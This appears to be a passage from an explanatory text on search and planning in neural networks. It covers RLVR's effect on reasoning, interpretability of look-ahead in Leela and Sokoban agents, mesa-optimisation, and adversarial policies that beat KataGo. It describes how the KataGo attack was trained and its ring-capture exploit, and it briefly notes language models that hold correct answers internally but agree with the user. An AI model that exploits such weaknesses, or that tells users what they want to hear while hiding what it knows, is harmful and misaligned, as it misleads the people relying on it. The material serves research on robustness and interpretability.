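In chess, the model alone was 1,317 points better than the crude search, and 100 simulations added little. In Connect Four, it was only 98 points better, and the same number of simulations added 244. The table slightly overstates the effect of search because the model alone used the single most likely value for each move, while the versions with search used an average over all possible values. In chess, switching to the average added 50 points without any search. This difference is too small to explain the contrast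 between the games, which Schultz and colleagues tentatively attribute to the games' different complexity.

In Schultz and colleagues' chess search, the model handles more of the search than AlphaZero's network, which leaves the rules of the game to the program. Their model predicts the position after each move, the legal replies and the result of a finished game. The program still runs the tree search, and it gives a score of minus infinity to any branch where the model's output is badly formed. For Hex, a conventional game engine handled the rules because the model had not learned them well enough.

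Schultz and colleagues also tested the version that writes out its own search tree. This version is the same model fine-tuned on a mixture of its original data and written trees whose positions Stockfish had scored. The prompt sets how many moves the tree includes at each position and how many moves deep it goes.

The model's playing strength rose with the size of the tree it wrote, up to trees four moves wide and two deep. The weights were the same at every size, so the extra training can't explain the rise. On 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. The gain in strength suggests that the written tree usually helps, although a correct shape doesn't guarantee that the scores are right or that the final choice follows from them. Schultz and colleagues stopped these games once either side had a decisive advantage, because the model had not learned from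 its training trees to find the quickest win.

Schultz and colleagues describe their method as distilling the search procedure into the model. Their model learned the steps of the search and writes them out, so the search has moved from program code into generated text. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained their network on the results of a search, and it has to produce each score in one forward pass.

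### Training a model on its own best answers

Developers can distil best-of-n sampling too, by training a language model on the answers the evaluator selects. If this worked completely, the model would do as well in one attempt as it previously did in n.

The possible gain can be calculated for problems with a definite right answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, pass@k is 34% with eight attempts and 96% with 64. With a perfect checker, best-of-64 would return a right answer 96% of the time, and complete distillation would raise the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to the same level.

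This training uses only answers that the model could already write. On any one problem, selection can make right answers more common, but it can't supply one if the model's probability of writing a right answer is zero. The effect on other problems is harder to predict, because training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train models to reason, resembles this procedure. The model writes several answers to each training problem, often eight, and a program checks them. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

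Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how much of the benefit of repeated sampling ends up in the weights after training. For six algorithms for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they compared the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt (pass@1) with the share the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). On problems like those used in training, the trained models' pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points lower than the original model's pass@256.

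### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue and colleagues also made the stronger claim that RLVR, as currently practised, gives a model no new reasoning ability. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

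A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems in a collection of school mathematics. It had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which would fit their account well, but they checked this on only two problems.

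By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat the original model at every number of attempts. This kind of training, called distillation, can give the student solutions that it would never have written itself.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, one of several replies from 2026, largely accepts the diagnosis for standard training. If all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce, and these are exactly the problems on which new ability would show. The paper argues that training with a curriculum can still extend what a model can solve.

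Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, also accept that pass@256 tends to fall, but they dispute the conclusion. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is about 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

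Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. Every training answer was wrong, so the updates could only discourage wrong answers, which was apparently enough to produce the gain. This is good evidence that the falling curves come from how developers usually train, and that reinforcement learning need not cause them.

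Chen and colleagues report that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence for new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

The difference between making an answer more likely and adding an ability is also less clear than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills, and that this produces longer solutions the original model did not have. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step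 to 90%, the model completes the solution 12% of the time. Someone measuring pass@256 would record this as a new ability, even though the original model could already do each step half the time.

Other replies question the measurements. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) finds that most reported crossovers, in which the original model overtakes the trained one, are not statistically established at usual sample sizes. Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison by cutting off the two models' answers at different rates. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the crossover was real for two models with 1.5 billion parameters and absent for two with 7 billion. Yue and colleagues had mostly used a limit of about 16,000 tokens. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. If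 the two larger models had such a loss, it was too small to produce a crossover.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gives the most detailed breakdown of where the gains in pass@1 come from. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics, and divided each change into three parts:

- Finishing is the part due to completing more answers before the token limit.
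- Reliability is the part due to being right more often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the part due to problems that the original model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the original models often ran out of room, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this came from knowledge the original models already had. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the originals at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models' average success rate on these problems was 0.68 and the originals' was 0.44, but the originals reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens.

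Where the original models already had enough room, the gain was mostly in reliability. Solving problems that had been out of reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, since a model that solves it one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang re-examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five held up as real gains.

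For released models of this kind, the evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues' description, though all of Yang's original models had already learned from stronger ones by distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that reinforcement learning can't add ability, and Chen and colleagues' experiment makes that claim doubtful. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

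### Habit or search

If a system's rating drops only slightly when external search is removed, most of its skill is in the network's weights. The network could reach that rating either by recognising good moves or by comparing continuations within its layers, so the result does not show which it does.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in their networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. They noted that a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, in which case a deeper network could search further. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, and then fell slightly with 32. The overall rise up to 16 layers, though uneven, is roughly what one would expect from a network that searches, but recognising complicated patterns also takes layers.

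Impressive single moves are also ambiguous evidence of whether a network calculates ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes a network that finds the start of a famous plan in which the grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up the board. A person would probably have to calculate to find such a plan. The network might calculate too, or it might have learned that kings belong on certain squares in positions like that one.

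A network may search internally even if it plays much worse without external search. AlphaGo Zero's raw network could have been comparing a few continuations in its layers and still have been rated 2,130 Elo points below a program that ran thousands of simulations per move.

The language-model experiments also don't reveal whether the model searches internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) left models' internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged but altered the distribution of final outputs. That agrees with the view that training mostly changes which answers a model is likely to give, but the evidence covers only one kind of error.

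In Yang's own small training run, reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" that signal backtracking in a model's written reasoning. The model was right just as often on problems it could finish both before and after training. It may have learned to do some of that exploring without writing it down, or the exploring may never have helped, since its success rate would be the same in either case.

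## Studies of what happens inside the network

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to tell whether it recognises good moves or calculates them. This work is called interpretability. Its most detailed results on search come from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, studied with the tree search switched off, and from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban and never had a search program.

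### Probing, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as where a chess piece will land two moves from now. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers train a second probe on a network with random weights, or on the board position alone, and compare the two probes' accuracy.

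Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a position and then on a slightly altered version in which a different move is best. The researcher then reruns the original position, replacing a few activations with those from the altered one. If the network now gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information it needed.

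The ablations in these studies remove much less than a whole tree search. The researcher sets an activation or a connection to zero and measures what changes.

The studies of Leela measure such changes in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. From a starting probability of 50%, a fall of 1 leaves 27% and a fall of 2 leaves 12%.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

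Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. A researcher can therefore study what the network stores for a particular square and where that information goes.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller chess network could solve, because those probably need no calculation. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

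In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it should store important information on h4 when choosing the knight move, even though the knight does not move to that square.

Patching confirmed this across the puzzles. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the other square that had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square they had altered. Patching that square cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The comparison is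 demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

The important square also changed from layer to layer. It was the altered square in the early layers, the target of the third move in the middle layers, and the target of the first move in the late layers. Information about the future move seemed to travel back to the present one. Jenner and colleagues found that a single attention head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. When they set the one number that controls this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

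Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move to h4, for instance, they cut the connections leading out of h4 in the rook heads only. The network could still represent the rook's arrival on h4, but it could no longer use those heads to compute what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, such cuts lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

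A probe given the first move's target identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

The three methods give consistent results, which are hard to explain without some form of look-ahead. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that it had solved. Their filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

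### Following more than one line

Jenner and colleagues tested only the correct line in each puzzle and did not claim to have found search, which would require the network to compare several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked in the same network for longer lines and alternative lines.

Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' turns and starting with the move about to be played. The seventh move is therefore the player's own fourth. The evidence gets weaker with distance. For the seventh move, a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching had a small effect.

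The mechanism seems to be fairly general. L12H12 responds most strongly when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move goes somewhere else. It responds whether this pattern begins on the first move or the third. A network that had memorised separate rules for each depth would be less likely to reuse a component like this. The look-ahead also varies with the type of position. L12H12 matters most when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer matters more when it is not.

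To test for alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation after each. The moves also had to land on different squares so that patching could separate the two lines. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

Patching the target of the first move in one line made the network more likely to choose the other line. Patching the target of the third move in one line often had the same effect, so the network's choice between the two moves depends partly on what it represents further along each line.

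This is the best evidence that Leela's network does something like search, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one move raises the others. Suppose the network gives two moves equal scores and the rest almost no probability. If patching lowers the score of the second move by 1 in log odds, the first rises from 50% to 73%, even if nothing inside the network compared them. Cruz also found that L12H12 carried information back within each line separately when both lines had the pattern it responds to. The network may be looking ahead along the two lines in parallel and comparing them only when the output ranks the moves.

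Whether this makes the network an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on what those final scores represent. Training taught the policy to predict how often a tree search would visit each move. These predictions tend to be high for winning moves, but nobody has shown that the network makes them by scoring continuations for their chances of winning. Cruz likewise concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

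### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Even where look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues examined this using a technique called the logit lens to read out a move from every layer of Leela's network. They passed the activations after each layer through the part of the network that produces move probabilities, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero.

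The moves read out this way generally improve with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between layers, the rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. The correct solution to a puzzle was often the top choice in a middle layer but no longer the top choice at the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, alongside 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network could play the rest of the winning line once the first move was made for it. The solution usually began with a forcing move, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

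Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching, ablation and probing gave much the same pattern, though the effects were somewhat smaller and the best probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%. The network was evidently still looking ahead along the winning line, even though it chose another move.

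It is less certain that look-ahead caused the solution to rank first in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the connection in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 30% of the puzzles, compared with 10% when they cut all the other connections in that head. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%. These percentages are minimums because information can also travel by other routes. But in many of the remaining puzzles, a simpler pattern may have been enough to suggest the move.

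### Why the network changes its answer

In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final part of the last layer displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues analysed what the late layers favoured using the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which measure features such as king safety and threats. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

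A habit of playing safe would help in most games but hurt in puzzles that call for a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation with steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a network's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. They steered the network at layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, and chose the steering strength using a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that collection. Within the collection, it solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

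The 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the network had found and then suppressed. About 98% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggression should help. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the larger collection that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to bring back. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their steering directions merely favoured captures, checks and similar moves. That bias accounted for part of the effect, but three of the four directions related to safety worked better than it would predict. Caution is therefore a likely cause of the forgetting, though they don't explain how the network's weights produce it.

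In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose. But the value output was evaluating positions one move later than the policy. In the puzzle position itself, it gave an average winning chance of only 21.6%, and a loss was more likely than a win. After the correct move, the average winning chance was 75.6%. The two outputs agree about the puzzle position, and the network detects the win only after the first move has been played.

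### What tree search does with the forgotten puzzles

Playing a move and evaluating the result is exactly what Leela's external search does. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the same puzzles with different limits on the number of positions, or nodes, in the search. They also ran a version whose policy came from the penultimate layer, before most of the forgetting happens. This table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move:

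| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, penultimate-layer policy | Solved puzzles, penultimate-layer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's first choice, which is wrong in every forgotten puzzle by definition. With eight nodes, it solves more than half of them. The neglected move gains visits because the value output for the resulting position is high, as with move B in the worked example of AlphaZero's search.

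The final layer is a far stronger policy than the penultimate layer in whole games, even though the penultimate layer does better on forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues selected those puzzles because the final layer fails on them, just as they selected the solved puzzles because it succeeds. The comparison does show that the final layer's cautious move choices are a disadvantage in the forgotten puzzles, since the engine needs more search to overcome them.

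Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search with the settings that Leela's developers had used to generate training data. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution. The network's caution is probably a tendency that worked well in the games it was trained on and carried over to positions where it doesn't.

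The training search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

### Sokoban agents that plan without a search program

Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches, so it may have picked up look-ahead by imitation. The Sokoban agents instead learned by model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. They had no search results to imitate, no search program, and no built-in model of what each action would do. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that MCTSnet also learned, the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

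Their network, a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), also differs from Leela's in structure. Its three layers run three times before each action, and it keeps its internal state from one action to the next. A calculation can therefore continue over many steps instead of having to fit into one pass through 15 layers, as in Leela's network. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels when they can do more computation before acting. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that showing the network the opening position ten times before it acts raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

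If an agent performs better when given extra time, that suggests it is planning but doesn't prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square from the activations stored at that square: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

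Over time, some of these routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, sometimes several at once, a procedure known as bidirectional search. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues offer these examples as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan that the probes read out predicted its later actions better as the wait went on.

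To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations to represent the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. After edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% of attempts for walking and 4.1% for pushing a box. In the first layer, the box edits succeeded in only 56.2% of attempts.

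Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the agent during the first fifth of its training. They found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the agent using the extra time to improve those plans.

### How the Sokoban agent builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and worked out much of the procedure from the weights of another DRC agent. The agent's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers with the same layout as the board. They found that 59 of these channels, which they call path channels, directly represent future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

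One experiment tested whether the agent depends on the path channels by repeatedly erasing what they had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the other 37 channels were erased in the same way. This difference could partly reflect the larger number of path channels, of which there are 59, but erasing random sets of only 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

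The network builds a route in these channels in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the board place the first activations next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy an activation from one square to the next along its direction of movement. Some extend routes forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. A weaker set lets a route turn a corner, so routes tend to go straight until something is in the way.
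3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the route, which erases its last few squares and lets another route develop. This works as a form of backtracking.
4. When two routes compete for the same box, each direction suppresses the others on that square, and the strongest one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, a slight advantage for one route grew until the other disappeared. After they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also used their account to get the agent, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the plan extension kernels 1.4 times stronger. Four agents from other training runs had the same kinds of components.

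Taufeeque and colleagues found that directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86% of cases, against 83% for edits based on probes from earlier work. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figures were 53% and 21%. They attribute the difference to probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well but be a poor guide to what causes it.

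### Whether the Sokoban agent has an objective

The Sokoban agent comes much closer to search than anything found so far in Leela's network. It develops alternative routes, drops those that fail and settles on one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimiser, with an internal planning process and a learned value function, which estimates how good each option is.

The planning process is well established, but the value function is more debatable. Taufeeque and colleagues locate it in the path channels themselves, where targets contribute positive activation, obstacles contribute negative activation, and the route with the strongest activation is chosen. The same numbers therefore serve as both the plan and its score. The activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, so the score omits the 0.1-point penalty the agent received for each step in training. The agent still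 usually takes the shorter route, because the plan extension kernels complete it sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

The agent's representation of targets and obstacles arguably counts as the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Its preference for short routes does not, because it is a by-product of the procedure. Someone who read only the scores would miss this preference. The agent is a good example of learned search, but less clearly one of a learned objective that one could find and inspect separately.

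The network without a search program is the one that learned to search, which fits the theory that built-in search makes learned search unnecessary. But the Sokoban network and Leela differ in too many other ways for the contrast to support that theory. The Sokoban network can repeat its calculations, unlike Leela's, and routes across a grid are easier to represent than chess variations. Sokoban levels also resemble the randomly generated mazes for which even *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* made an exception. A proper test would train the same network on the same game with and without an external search, and none of these studies did so.

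### Evidence from language models

Researchers know less about whether language models plan within a forward pass. Jenner and colleagues cite Pal and others (2023), who used probing to find that a language model's activations at one token partly reveal the tokens it will write later. Pal and others did not focus on whether those representations influence the next token. Patching and ablation established that kind of influence in Leela.

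Small models trained on artificial tasks give clearer results. Brinkmann and others (2024) worked out the algorithm a small transformer uses to find paths through tree-shaped diagrams, though Jenner and colleagues point out that this model and its task are much simpler than chess. However, Sandmann and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. So when a language model's output looks like the result of a calculation, that is weak evidence that its layers performed one.

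*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and others, is among the most ambitious attempts to trace a large model's internal steps. It studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues note that its explanations hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of the weights, like theirs, applies to every input. They consider it an open question whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are internally optimising for a goal.

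Language models show something similar to Leela's forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer could be read from a model's middle layers but was missing from its output. In one study the prompt contained false examples, and in another the model tended to agree with the user. Researchers had not shown in either case that a search or look-ahead procedure produced the correct answer.

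Sandmann and colleagues suspect that such habits would be harder to correct in a language model that reasons in text. Leela's tree search can select a good move even when the policy gives it a low probability, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no equivalent search. They argue that this training would therefore rarely correct a habit that keeps the model from writing correct solutions. They are reasoning by analogy with chess, and they leave open whether such overrides affect mathematical reasoning.

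## Game and translation tests in which more search does not help

Leela's tree search solved nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. It failed on the rest mostly because the value output misjudged the position after the right move. An external search can therefore correct a network's mistake or repeat it, depending on the network's outputs further down the tree.

Suppose the network's value output is off by about 0.4 in each position, in a random direction. If these errors are independent, an average over 100 positions will be off by only about 0.04. But if the output is also 0.3 too high in every position of a branch, the average will stay about 0.3 too high however many positions it includes. The search can remove this shared error only by reaching positions that the network scores correctly, or finished games that the rules score. A longer search helps if those positions are close enough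 to reach.

### An adversary for KataGo

The best-known example of an inherited error comes from Go, where a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

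The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights. They made the opponent harder in steps, first with later versions of KataGo's network and then with more search.

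The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked against KataGo without search, but rarely when KataGo searched even briefly. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. Elo ratings can't represent the results, because amateurs easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, who beat amateurs.

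Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 600 visits per move and varied KataGo's search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

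However, the decline doesn't prove that KataGo judged the rings better, because the adversary predicted KataGo's moves from the raw network, and those predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. An earlier adversary won all its games when Wang and colleagues had it predict the moves by running KataGo's full search.

### How far away the capture is

To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. A Go expert among them chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, each marking its last chance to win. More search improved KataGo's judgement of these positions. It ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

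KataGo was then tested on five positions from games it had lost to the fully trained adversary when searching with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

In such games, KataGo's value output typically puts its winning chance above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The value output is therefore wrong at nearly every position in the branch, and the search has to reach the capture to correct it. The fully trained adversary had played against opponents with far more search during training, and its captures took longer to complete. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. If each position offers ten plausible moves, looking two moves further multiplies the number of lines by a hundred.

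The network's activations also suggest that the fault is in its evaluation. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

Other Go programs have the weakness too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which the best human players almost never beat. The Go expert learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

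### Defences since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

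Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table shows their win rates, with the defended program's visits per move in brackets:

| Defended program | Adversary | With less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |
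| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |

Eight times as much search almost eliminated the weakness in the last row, but extra search helped much less in the other rows. Tseng and colleagues compared the benefit of extra search with what a program gains when it plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defended programs gained much more slowly against the strongest adversaries than a program does against its copy.

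After each round, the nine-round program usually beat all the adversaries it had played, but it still lost to new variants of the ring that look much the same to a person. It also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the network it started from.

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails for large rings. The transformer's losses show that convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

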